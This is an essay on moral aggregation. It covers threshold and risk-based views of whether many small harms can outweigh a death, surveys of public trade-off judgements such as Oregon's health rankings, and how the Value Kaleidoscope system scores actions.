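Liao and Lim propose a fixed threshold based on what people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life. Claims above it, such as those against death, paralysis or the loss of a finger, can always be added together and weighed against one another. Claims below it, such as those against liver spots or hangovers, never count against a claim above it. Liao and Lim argue that this view keeps transitivity, contraction consistency and separability, because the side of the threshold a claim falls on does not depend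 on the claims it competes with.

To achieve this, they accept less appealing verdicts. They place a very bad case of flu above the threshold, so enough such cases would outweigh a death. They also prefer a version on which an agent choosing between two groups with minor complaints may help either, so she may cure one person's hangover instead of a thousand people's. No number of harms just below the threshold could outweigh one just above it.

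| Position | Conditions it gives up | A verdict its defenders must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Voorhoeve's principle | Transitivity, contraction consistency and separability | Save 1,000 arms rather than 999 arms and a million legs if someone else is dying |
| Mann's pairwise rule | The same three, but contraction consistency only in circles | Turn round for the broken legs when a boulder blocks the way to the dying person |
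| Rüger's constraints | Transitivity for choices, but not for outcomes | Let a sore throat decide which of two people lives |
| Hart's matching rule | Transitivity, contraction consistency and Weak Additivity | Reverse two separate choices when the wards merge |
| Liao and Lim's threshold | None of the three they discuss | Let enough cases of bad flu outweigh a death |
| Full aggregation | None | Let enough headaches outweigh a death |

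Full aggregation satisfies every condition as long as the strength of a claim does not depend on which options are available. Each boat has a fixed total, so the ranking of boats cannot be circular, and adding a passenger can only raise the total. But a full aggregationist has to give up the judgement that Jones should be freed however many people are watching, and Kamm's judgement that a sore throat should not decide who lives.

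According to Rüger, Broome proved that an ordering of outcomes is separable if and only if it is additive. This explains why a ceiling on small harms, which preserves transitivity, still makes the badness of one person's headache depend on how many other people have one. Rüger does not apply the proof directly to limited aggregation, because a cyclic relation is not an ordering.

If separability and full aggregation are nearly the same, a critic who uses separability against limited aggregation comes close to assuming her conclusion. Someone who thinks a headache stops mattering when a life is at stake already denies that the rest of the situation can be set aside. Tomlin's rule about additions is a better test, because people who reject full aggregation also find it plausible.

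## What changes when the harms are only risks?

In the cases so far, the agent knows who will suffer what, but governments, doctors and drivers seldom do. A new road or medicine exposes many people to a small chance of serious harm, and if enough people use it, one of them will probably die. Most people think such risks are often worth taking for quite minor benefits. Anyone who says that no number of minor benefits can outweigh a life has to explain how both judgements can be right.

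### Five million risks and five million headaches

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues against a principle he calls Worse, according to which one premature death is worse than any number of people having a moderate headache for 24 hours. He thinks most people who accept this principle also accept premises that contradict it.

1. It is better that one person die than that five million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
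2. It is better that five million people each bear that risk than that each of them have the headache.
3. "Better than" is transitive.
4. So it is better that one person die than that five million people have the headache.

The first premise rests on a case from Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013). An agent can direct a deadly gas so that it certainly kills one person, or let it expose five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each. On average, five of them would die. The chance that nobody would die is about 0.7 per cent, and the chance that at least two would is about 96 per cent. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time can reject the premise, since the one person faces certain death and each of the others faces only a tiny risk. But she would then have to spare him even if doing so exposed five billion people to the same risk and killed about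 5,000.

To support the second premise, Norcross points out that people with headaches drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, although they might die on the way. If five million people each make a drive with a one-in-a-million risk of death, each acts sensibly, and about five of them die. Norcross moves from what is reasonable for each person to how good the result is overall. A defender of Worse can reject this step, because she already thinks that five deaths are worse than any number of headaches. She then has to say that five million sensible decisions make things worse, although each driver risked her own life for her own relief.

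Temkin rejects the third premise. Dougherty adds that many non-consequentialists object to ranking outcomes as better and worse, so they need not accept any of the premises.

### The chancy antidote

Dougherty therefore offers an argument about what an agent may do, starting from small risks that people take on one another's behalf. Driving a friend to the airport spares her the subway but slightly raises her chance of dying. Serving her raw fish instead of cooked also slightly raises that chance.

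Suppose someone has swallowed a poison that will give him a headache and then kill him. A reliable antidote will certainly save his life but won't cure the headache. A chancy antidote will do both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If that risk seems too high, it can be made smaller.

1. An agent may give one person the chancy antidote.
2. If she may give it to one person, she may give it to any number of people in turn.
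3. If she gives it to enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and that the rest will lose their headaches.
4. So she may make that result nearly certain.
5. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is also wrong to make it nearly certain.
6. So she may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving one life.

After a billion doses, the chance that someone has died is about 63 per cent, and after ten billion it is above 99.99 per cent. Dougherty claims only that nobody can consistently allow the antidote and also hold that saving a life takes priority over curing any number of headaches. He does not say whether to accept the conclusion or reject the first step.

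One reply is that a person may ignore a tiny risk if she takes it once, but not if she will take it very many times, as Parfit wrote in 1984. Dougherty thinks this is mistaken when the risks are independent. If someone wonders whether she left the gas on, the sensible choice depends on the risk that day, not on how often she has taken it before. As with the repeated doses of painkiller, he allows an exception where one act affects the next, such as putting more children on a lifeboat whose chance of sinking doubles with each child added.

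One could also reply by denying the fifth step and saying that a long series of small risks differs morally from a single act with the same result. Dougherty sees no reason for the distinction, since a long enough series makes the result as close to certain as anyone likes. But people do judge the two differently. Few would condemn a lifetime of lifts to the airport, while many would condemn someone who chose in a single act to let one person die to relieve a billion other people's headaches.

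### Choosing before anyone knows who will lose

The same reasoning can justify a general rule. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know which member of society they will turn out to be. Suppose a million and one people are behind this veil. One will die without help, the others will have headaches, and a rescuer can either save the one or cure the headaches. If each person would accept a risk of death of about one in a million to avoid a headache, they will all choose a rule that cures the headaches.

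On this approach, the number of small harms needed to outweigh a death depends on the largest risk of dying a person would take to avoid one of them. If she would accept at most a one-in-ten-million risk to avoid a headache, it takes about ten million headaches to match a death. The strengths stipulated earlier, 1 for a headache and 1,000 for a death, imply that people would take a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying to avoid a mild headache. Hardly anyone would, so 1 is far too high for the headache. A lower value would raise the outweighing number but leave it finite.

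The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, explains why people who don't know who will win or lose tend to favour adding up harms and benefits. In that situation, the rule that gives each person the best prospects is roughly the one with the best total. This result depends on how cautious people are. Rawls assumed that they would be extremely cautious, so he did not conclude that they would choose the rule with the best total.

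Scanlon objected in 1982 that a rule may be a good bet for someone with an equal chance of being anybody, but those who do worst under it may still reasonably reject it if an alternative would leave nobody nearly as badly off. Kamm similarly thinks that even if it was reasonable for everyone to accept a small risk of dying so that a society could invest in headache cures such as aspirin, it may still be wrong to leave a man to die now to cure millions of headaches.

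Fried asks why the later moment should decide the matter. The woman who agreed to the rule beforehand has the same attachments when she turns out to be the victim and objects, but she now knows more. Fried thinks contractualists have mostly assumed the later point of view without defending it.

### Before the event or after it

Philosophers call these two points of view ex ante and ex post. Judging a risky act ex ante means judging it by each person's prospects beforehand, so a one-in-a-million risk of death gives someone only a very weak claim against the act. Judging it ex post means judging it by the harms people end up suffering, so if someone is going to die, there is a strong claim against the act even though nobody knows who that will be.

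*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) discusses a vaccine that would protect a hundred million children against a serious but non-fatal disease. The vaccine would give each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Suppose that all the children will catch the disease without the vaccine. Suppose also that a claim to escape the disease has strength 100 and that, as before, a claim counts against another only if it is at least a fifth as strong.

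Ex ante, vaccination spares each child a harm of 100 and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a harm of 1,000, which is an expected harm of 0.001. No child has a complaint, so the doctors should vaccinate. Ex post, about a hundred children will die from the vaccine, and each of them has a claim of nearly 1,000. The disease is too mild to count against a death, so a limited aggregationist who judges ex post must leave a hundred million children to fall ill. A full aggregationist would vaccinate on either approach, since the total harm is ten billion from the illnesses and about 100,000 from the deaths.

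This is the standard objection to judging ex post. Francis finds it persuasive but not decisive, because someone might care more about what actually happens to the children who die than about what their prospects were. But the ex post approach forbids almost everything when extended to other activities, because nearly any useful activity will eventually kill someone who could have objected to it. Fried calls this "moral gridlock," borrowing Broome's phrase.

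The usual objection to judging ex ante comes from cases like Francis's second, in which an agent can save either Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die, or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million.

| Choice | Judged ex ante | Judged ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate 100 million children or let them catch the disease | Vaccinate | Do not vaccinate |
| Save Ted or the 800 whom the lottery will pick | Save Ted | Save the 800 |

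Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying, so ex ante the strength of each claim is only 0.1, far too weak to count against Ted's 1,000. But letting 800 people die to save one, only because nobody yet knows who the 800 are, seems clearly wrong. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante approach, accepts that total well-being must sometimes outweigh such claims. But if it can do so without restriction, enough headaches will again outweigh a life.

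Many contractualists mix the two approaches, giving a harm its full weight when its victim is known and discounting it otherwise. Scanlon would free Jones from the transmitter room. He would also let a broadcaster build new transmission towers for better reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, provided the workers agree to the risk and the builders take adequate precautions. Fried thinks this difference comes down to whether the harm is certain, and that certainty depends on how one describes the act. Giving ten million people a flu vaccine that kills one recipient in a million can be truthfully described as posing a tiny risk to each person or as killing about ten people.

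She also cites Sophia Reibetanz's case of a mine in a field where a hundred labourers work. A passer-by can disarm it but will catch pneumonia if he does. If he leaves it, one unknown labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each labourer's complaint is discounted for the one-in-a-hundred chance of being the one injured, which makes it a tenth as strong as the passer-by's. The mixed approach therefore permits him to walk away.

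Fried concludes that the principles contractualists propose either amount to aggregation or would rule out nearly all action if applied beyond unusual cases. She limits this claim to socially useful activities that endanger others, and she grants that contractualists may reach the same results for different reasons. Her claim is a little too strong for the ex ante approach, which matches simple addition only when risks and benefits are spread fairly evenly. If people living beside a factory bear most of the danger, each of them may have a strong complaint about her own prospects. Fried acknowledges such cases but thinks they are exceptions.

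### Two attempts to extend limited aggregation

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar tries to show that a limited aggregationist can avoid both objections. He thinks advances in artificial intelligence have made it more urgent to state ethical theories formally enough to handle risk.

The obvious method is to work out which claims count in each possible outcome, then average the value of meeting them, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that Xavier has a fatal illness and a 10 per cent chance that a billion other people have headaches. A cure for Xavier is worth a million, and a cure for a headache is worth 1. Treating Xavier has an expected value of 990,000. The headaches count only if Xavier turns out to be well, and the chance that he is well and the others are ill is one in a thousand. Treating the headaches therefore has an expected value of a million,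 so by this method the agent should treat them. However likely Xavier's illness is, enough headaches would outweigh it, and the protection for his life would never apply in practice.

Lazar wants a principle that meets four conditions. Small risks to many people should be able to outweigh a larger risk to one when the possible harms are similar. No number of headaches should outweigh a high risk of death to one person, but enough headaches should outweigh a very low risk of death. Starting a long series of low risks should sometimes be permissible even though someone will very probably die by the end. He finds that an ex ante principle fails the first condition and an ex post principle fails the last.

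His preferred principle combines them by comparing one person's prospects with the harms that others may end up suffering. A person has a claim to protection unless the possible harms on the other side are so great that she would have a duty to bear the risk herself to prevent them. The agent discounts those harms by their probability and ignores any that are too small to count. A claim still gives way if the remaining harms together outweigh it. If no claims are left, the agent may do whatever gives the best expected total.

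| Risk of death on one side | Harm on the other side | Whom to protect |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent for Xavier | 90 per cent risk of a headache for any number of people | Xavier |
| 1 in 10,000 for Xavier | 90 per cent risk of a headache for each of ten million people | The ten million |
| 50 per cent for Xavier | One-in-a-million risk of death for each of ten million people | The ten million |
| 1 in 10,000 for each of 9,000 people | 90 per cent risk of a headache for a large enough number of people | Those with headaches |

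The first and last rows involve the same expected number of deaths, 0.9, but have opposite verdicts. In the first row one man faces nearly all the danger, while in the last nobody faces much of it. Lazar defends the difference by saying that claims are about respect, which depends on what the agent knows or ought to know about the risk to each person. He admits that this part of his view needs more argument. He also accepts that when one person in a billion will die and nobody knows who, the agent may prevent enough headaches instead of preventing the death. He suggests that those who cannot accept this should judge ex post and find a reason why a series of acts may impose a risk that a single act may not, which he thinks will be difficult.

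Francis starts with a harder case, in which an agent can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die. Removing the risk would save 800 lives on average, so a full aggregationist would protect New York. The usual ex ante version of limited aggregation favours the Texans because each New Yorker's claim is weak beforehand, and the usual ex post version favours them because it is unlikely that any New Yorker will die.

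Francis uses the lottery case to argue for New York. If the agent should save the 800 people the lottery will pick rather than save Ted, then a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death can count against a certain death. He thinks that whether someone's claim counts should depend only on what she stands to lose and on the individual claims against hers, not on how many others share her risk or whether they would all be unlucky together. So the New Yorkers' claims count here too, and at 0.1 each they total 800,000, against 100,000 for the Texans.

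To make this work, he separates three properties of a claim: how much it adds to the total, its power to stop smaller claims from counting, and its ability to keep counting against larger ones. The first two depend on the person's expected loss, and the third depends on the worst that might happen to her. A small risk of death therefore still counts against someone else's certain death, but it is too weak to stop claims about broken fingers or headaches from counting.

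An opponent can reply that the two New York cases differ in a way that matters. In the lottery, 800 people are sure to die. In the other case, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that an agent who protects New York will leave a hundred Texans to die and save nobody. Francis answers that this difference does not change any New Yorker's prospects, and that individual comparisons were the reason for rejecting full aggregation. That answer is less persuasive to someone who rejects full aggregation only because she finds its implications about headaches absurd.

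### Headaches against an unknown victim

Like Lazar, Francis lets enough trivial harms outweigh a death when nobody knows who will die. Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) argues from cases of risk that no form of limited aggregation can be adequate. According to Francis, Horton finds it bizarre to give a known person's life absolute priority over trivial harms but let those harms outweigh a statistical life, meaning the life of someone nobody can yet identify.

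Suppose one person in a group of a million will die, and an envelope contains her name. While the envelope is sealed, the agent may cure a vast number of headaches instead of saving her. Once it is open, the agent must save the person named, whoever it is. The agent therefore knows beforehand that opening the envelope will change her choice, so if she wants to go on curing headaches, she has a reason not to open it.

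Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that exactly similar arguments work in cases without risk, and that the real conflict is between limited aggregation and certain principles about choices over time. He gives reasons to reject those principles, including that they conflict with common intuitions about cyclical preferences. Limited aggregationists who already accept that a third boat can reverse a rescuer's choice may be willing to reject them too. The envelope case remains awkward, though, because opening the envelope does not put anyone in greater danger.

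Francis defends the distinction with an example about in-flight entertainment systems. Outdoor air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and these systems make up roughly 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to spending, making the systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, though he stresses that the true figure could be very different. Hardly anyone thinks that these deaths alone oblige airlines to remove the screens. If making the systems instead released a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, many more people would want production to stop.

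The example shows that people react differently to the two kinds of death, and the difference may come from their emotions. Fried thinks the horror of a visible, imminent death explains much of it. Someone who considers only the number of deaths has no reason to treat the chemical as worse than the pollution.

### Whether a government could follow the rule

A government has to let some number of small benefits outweigh a single expected death. Lazar mentions trees planted beside highways for their looks, one of which will eventually contribute to a fatal crash. A government that never allowed this would have to cut down the trees and ban driving for pleasure. A government that allows both accepts that some number of small benefits is enough, whether or not it has calculated that number. If a regulator permits a headache pill that kills one user in ten million, it accepts one death for about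 ten million relieved headaches.

Some of these policies can be justified without adding up benefits across people. Each person who takes the pill accepts a tiny risk for her own relief, as each vaccinated child does for protection against the disease. The trees and the aircraft screens are harder to defend this way, because the people who die may get little or none of the benefit. To permit them, an opponent of full aggregation has to accept that small benefits to some people can outweigh small risks to others, and that over a large population these risks will lead to some deaths.

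The rule can survive in the narrower form that Lazar and Francis give it, which covers a particular person who faces a high risk. It would then forbid a hospital to let a patient die to treat other people's headaches, but it would not apply to speed limits. Its defenders still have to say how high the risk must be and when a person counts as identified. Suppose a hospital knows that one of its million registered patients has a fatal condition, but not which one, and has decided to pay for headache treatment instead of the expensive drug that would save her. If a blood test then identifies her, the rule requires the hospital to stop the headache treatment and buy the drug, although she was just as ill the day before.

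## Do people add up small harms when asked?

In 1990, an Oregon state commission drew up a list that ranked tooth caps above treatment for fatal appendicitis because it added up benefits. The commission compared treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit equal to one year of life in full health. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cap costs $40 and gives the patient 0.4 QALYs, while an appendectomy costs $5,000 and gives 40. The cap ranks higher because it costs $100 per QALY and the operation costs $125, although the operation does its patient a hundred times as much good. For the price of one operation, the state could buy 125 caps, worth 50 QALYs in total. If the budget covered the caps but ran out before the operation, Medicaid would pay for the caps and the appendicitis patient would die.

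### What Oregon asked the public

The commission wanted its list to reflect public values. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) reports that interviewers made about 4,500 telephone calls to complete 1,001 interviews. They asked people to rate 23 symptoms and six limits on daily life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health), imagining that each problem was permanent. These ratings measure how bad a condition would be for one person, so they cannot show whether respondents would let 125 capped teeth outweigh a life.

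Oregon adapted its questions from a scale that Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California, which scores death as 0 and good health as 1. The Californian scale subtracts 0.17 for a category of symptoms that includes toothache, missing teeth and a runny nose. Anyone who adds up such scores has to count six people having runny noses for a year as worse than the loss of one healthy year.

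After a public outcry, Oregon stopped ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a treatment's net benefit, which the commission calculated partly from the ratings, had little influence on its place in the list.

In *Balancing small against large burdens*, Voorhoeve (2018) considers two explanations of the outcry. The usual one is that people give limited extra weight to patients with more to lose. A Norwegian committee has proposed counting a QALY for someone with a large health burden three times as much as a QALY for someone with a small one. With the invented figures, that weighting would rank the appendectomy first. But if the operation cost $15,000, or $375 per QALY, the caps would rank first again.

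Voorhoeve suggests instead that many people reject the trade no matter how many small harms it would prevent. The Dutch health care institute follows a rule of this kind. If an illness deprives a patient of less than a tenth of a QALY a year, money that could pay for life-saving treatment may not be spent on it. The outcry fits both explanations, so we can only distinguish them with a survey that asks people about numbers.

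### How many cures equal a life?

Health economists ask such questions using a method called person trade-off. They ask how many cures of a milder condition would be as good as curing, say, ten people of a serious one. Someone who replies that no number would be enough rejects full aggregation for that pair of conditions. A limited aggregationist should give this reply when the milder condition is trivial and name a number when it is itself grave.

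Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues surveyed economics students for *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices* (1996), partly to explain why Oregon's list had failed. According to Voorhoeve, 42 students compared saving ten people from fatal appendicitis with curing others of a hand cyst that caused a bulge and occasional minor pain, and with curing others of a benign brain tumour that caused frequent and often debilitating headaches.

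Damschroder and colleagues put similar choices to 827 Americans in 2007. Forty per cent said they would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than any number up to a million of paralysis in one foot, and 7 per cent said the same when the larger group had paraplegia. They then asked those who had always chosen the ten whether any number of people in the world would change their minds, and 59 per cent said no. Voorhoeve applies that 59 per cent to both the 40 per cent and the 7 per cent to estimate how many people would choose the ten however large the other group was.

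In his earlier paper on sympathy, Voorhoeve reports an online survey by Rüger with 532 respondents, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. The survey asked whether preventing some number of paraplegias should take priority over preventing one young adult's death, and then asked the same about day-long mild headaches. Voorhoeve says that people interested in aggregation were probably overrepresented, so the answers may not be typical even of philosophers.

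Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, wanted a sample closer to the general public, so they recruited 446 British adults through an online panel. Participants rated how hard it would be to live with a nail disease, paraplegia and a fatal autoimmune disorder. The final sample was 389, after the researchers excluded 53 people who did not rate the conditions in that order of severity and four faulty responses.

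Each respondent then advised a health system director who could fund only one of two programmes. Respondents first compared the programmes with 100 patients in each, and could choose either one or give both equal priority. Those who chose the programme for the fatal disorder then said how many patients the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding. They could give a number, say that such a number existed but they did not know it, or say that no number was large enough.

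| Survey | Grave harm | "No number" of the milder harm | "No number" of the more serious harm | Fits limited aggregation | Fits full aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 10 deaths | 40.5% (cyst) | 4.8% (brain tumour) | 35.7% | 59.5% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 10 cases of quadriplegia | 23.6% (foot paralysis) | 4.1% (paraplegia) | 19.5% | 76.4% |
| Rüger | 1 death | 95.1% (headache) | 32.0% (paraplegia) | 63.9% | 4.1% |
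| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 100 deaths | 71% (nail disease) | 13% (paraplegia) | 33% | 12% |

In all four surveys, many more people refuse to trade when the smaller harm is mild than when it is serious. But most respondents in Ubel's and Damschroder's surveys gave answers that a full aggregationist could accept. Damschroder's survey may understate how often people refuse, because its mildest harm, permanent paralysis of a foot, is still serious.

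In the British survey, 12 per cent of respondents always put the dying first, as non-aggregation requires, and 44 per cent fitted none of the three positions. Most of that 44 per cent gave equal priority to 100 people with the fatal disorder and 100 with paraplegia, which all three positions rule out if paraplegia is less bad than death. Some may have disliked having to choose. Damschroder and colleagues found such answers more common among people who were outraged by the idea of rationing. Luptakova and Voorhoeve point out that others could hold something like Taurek's view, on which a bystander may save a stranger from paraplegia rather than save someone else's life. That could explain the answers of about 20 per cent of all respondents, who gave equal priority although they had rated the conditions far apart.

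A similar pattern shows up with money. In a survey that Voorhoeve reviews, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden asked 642 British and Norwegian students to imagine that one poor person gains income while every rich person, however many there are, loses £1. They asked whether this would be a good idea if the gain were large enough. A third said yes and also denied that the poorest should always come first. Voorhoeve notes that losing £1 may not harm a rich person at all, and that some students may have objected to taking people's money rather than to the trade-off itself.

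Cowell and his colleagues call the underlying problem the tyranny puzzle. If the worst-off person has absolute priority, a tiny gain for him justifies imposing costs on everyone else. If he has anything less, small gains for a large enough crowd justify sacrificing him. They proved that, in large enough populations, rejecting both tyrannies means giving up at least one attractive condition, such as the condition that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one does not make the distribution worse. The students who rejected both therefore faced much the same difficulty as limited aggregationists.

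### Compromise between groups

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) studied a different question, how to share benefits between groups that want different things. None of their scenarios involves rescuing someone from a grave harm. They compared two rules for choosing a policy. The utilitarian sum multiplies each group's benefit by the group's size and adds the results. The Nash product raises each group's benefit to the power of its size and multiplies the results, so for groups of equal size one can just multiply the benefits. The example below shows three proposals to cut the average cost of a medical visit for three equal groups.

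| Proposal | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $101 | $101 | $1 | 203 | 10,201 |
| B | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |
| C | $51 | $51 | $1 | 103 | 2,601 |

The sum favours A, but the product favours B because multiplication heavily penalises a proposal that leaves any group with almost nothing. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, so a rise from $1 to $2 counts as much as a rise from $50 to $100.

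The Nash product still lets many small losses outweigh one large loss. Suppose a policy gives one person 101 units and everyone else 100, and the alternative gives him 1 unit and everyone else 101. If each person counts as a separate group, the alternative has the higher utilitarian sum once there are 101 other people, and the higher Nash product once there are 464.

Moore and colleagues told American participants that their local health department wanted feedback on proposals to cut waiting times, travel or costs, or to lengthen lives. Each proposal gave each of three equal-sized groups a benefit of 1, 51 or 101, and participants chose the "best compromise" from three proposals. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, so the researchers tested a selection of those and some in which the rules agreed.

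In the cases of disagreement, participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. With bar charts, participants chose the product's proposal in 145 to 165 of 216 answers, depending on the charts. They also preferred the product's proposals to those of a rule that does the most for the worst-off group. But when the product and the sum selected the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, compared with about 44 expected from guessing. Many of them probably struggled with the figures, so the results with charts are better evidence.

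The researchers put the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of each rule's steps. GPT-4 preferred the Nash product to the sum by a wider margin than the human participants did. In the scenarios built from 1, 51 and 101 where the two rules agreed, GPT-4 chose the proposal both rules favoured more often than chance only when the prompt described the Nash product's steps. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models did worse. These models are several generations old, and a preference for balanced compromises would not show how a model weighs headaches against a death.

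Moore and colleagues also searched existing data for cases where the rules disagree. One source was Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists and scores the values for and against an action. They report that the rules disagree in 15 per cent of its cases, but their counts, 1,521 out of 98,694, come to 1.5 per cent.

### Wording and large numbers

Part of the gap between the surveys probably comes from their wording. Ubel and colleagues asked how many cures would equal the benefit of saving ten lives, whereas the British survey asked which programme to fund. Someone could believe that curing a billion cysts does more total good than saving ten lives and still think it wrong to let the ten people die. Damschroder and colleagues tested both kinds of question and found that people were far more likely to answer "no number" when choosing whom to treat than when comparing benefits.

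Equal-priority answers also depend on wording. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve's review, Damschroder and colleagues found that 43 per cent of people gave such answers when asked which group benefited more, but only 12 per cent did when reminded that the other group would go untreated. Luptakova and Voorhoeve varied which treatments respondents were told the health system already covered. Respondents who read that it covered the fatal disorder gave more "no number" answers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, income and other characteristics.

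The size of the numbers also matters. Of the Americans who refused to trade at a million, 41 per cent did not keep refusing when the number could rise to everyone in the world. In a 1998 Spanish survey, most of the 83 students preferred saving ten newborns to treating a "very large number" of people, for example 100,000, for moderate pain. They might have answered differently for a billion.

People who do name numbers are not always consistent. If someone judges that curing 20 people of a moderate condition is as good as curing ten of a severe one, and that curing 30 people of a mild condition is as good as curing ten of the moderate one, then they should judge that curing 60 people of the mild condition is as good as curing ten of the severe one. When Ubel and colleagues asked students to compare the mild and severe conditions directly, the students tended to give a lower number than their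 other answers implied. The researchers concluded that such questions could not replace the established methods of rating health states until they produced more consistent answers.

One explanation of the refusals is that each additional victim makes less of an impression than the last. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that people may feel little difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. If the feeling had a ceiling, no number of cysts would seem to outweigh ten deaths. Voorhoeve replies that research on how people perceive numbers does not support a ceiling, since the perceived size of a number seems to grow roughly with its logarithm, which has no upper limit.

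He proposes two tests of his explanation, that people refuse out of respect for whoever has most at stake. Researchers could ask the same people whether they may cure their own condition instead of saving a stranger's life, and check whether the conditions for which they say yes are the ones they allow to add up. They could also look for circular choices, which his principle predicts and a ceiling rules out. Luptakova and Voorhoeve did neither, and they say their survey cannot show how people decide which harms count.

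The British survey took respondents about six minutes on average and gave them no chance to discuss their answers, but its sample is the closest to the general public and its questions were about whom to help. The survey suggests that most people think no number of very minor harms can outweigh a life. Only about a third also let more serious harms add up and give priority to the worse condition when the groups are equal, so limited aggregation is the most common of the three positions but not the majority view.

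## Which side does a system that adds up scores take?

The position a program takes on aggregation depends on what its designers choose to score. A program that gives every patient a positive score and adds the scores up cannot agree with most respondents in the British survey, who would not trade lives for any number of cured nail diseases. A program may instead score kinds of consideration, such as health or honesty, in which case the number of patients may not affect its verdict.

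### How Value Kaleidoscope scores an action

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scoring method based on a language model that lists the values, rights and duties bearing on an action. The researchers started with 31,000 situations that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, an earlier model that judges everyday actions. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation, 218,000 in all, and labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly doing either. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Kaleido, on these lists.

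1. Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties.
2. It gives each candidate a relevance score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the candidate is to bear on the action.
3. The system drops candidates that score below a cut-off. Values, rights and duties each have their own cut-off.
4. It drops any candidate that closely resembles a higher-scoring one of the same type. About eight entries remain on average.
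5. Kaleido estimates the valence of each remaining entry, meaning whether it supports or opposes the action.

The researchers say that the focus of the system is "on modeling diverse values and not on making judgments", but that it can easily produce a judgement with this formula:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here a is the action, v is an entry on the list, R is the entry's relevance and V(v|a) is its valence. The system multiplies relevance by valence for each entry and adds up the results.

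The formula does not specify the valence's numerical value. According to the *Value Kaleidoscope* code page, the model returns three probabilities for each entry: "supports", "opposes" and "either". Sorensen and colleagues do not mention turning these into a single signed number, such as +1 for support and −1 for opposition. They set "either" to zero when testing on judgements with no neutral option, and they measure how evenly the output is spread across the possible answers. These two details suggest that they total each probability separately across entries and compare the totals. When "either" is zero, a signed sum would give the same verdict, because it is positive exactly when the total for support is larger than the total for opposition.

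The code page gives these scores for biking to work instead of driving.

| Entry | Type | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | Duty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | Right | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Environmental sustainability | Value | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Health and fitness | Value | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
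| Right to a clean environment | Right | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | Duty | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Convenience | Value | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Duty to promote health | Duty | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Multiplying each probability by the entry's relevance and adding up the columns gives 5.37 for support, 0.74 for opposition and 1.81 for "either", so the formula favours biking. The three entries about the environment contribute 2.98 of the 5.37. The system checks for duplicates only within each type, so it can count the same concern separately as a value, a right and a duty.

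### What the scores leave out

Neither score measures how much is at stake. Kaleido learned relevance by predicting whether GPT-4 would list a value for a given situation, and its relevance scores correlate only weakly, at 0.25 to 0.31, with the share of people who consider the value relevant. Valence measures how likely an entry is to support or oppose the action, not how strongly it does so. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their product is the chance that an entry is relevant and on a particular side, and the sum is the expected number of entries on that side. The formula therefore counts pros and cons, and no entry can count for more than one. Sorensen and colleagues write that duties are sometimes weighty reasons that competing concerns cannot easily override, but the sum gives a duty no more weight than convenience.

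One situation in the training data is driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital. GPT-4 listed three entries in favour: her well-being, her right to healthcare and the duty to protect one's family. It listed five against: safety, other people's right to safety, the duty to drive responsibly, respect for the law and the duty to obey it. If each entry scores 1, the action loses five to three. That may be the right verdict, since such driving could kill someone. But the sum doesn't depend on how ill the wife is or how many other people are on the road, and it counts the law twice. If GPT-4 had listed the law once, the score would have been four to three.

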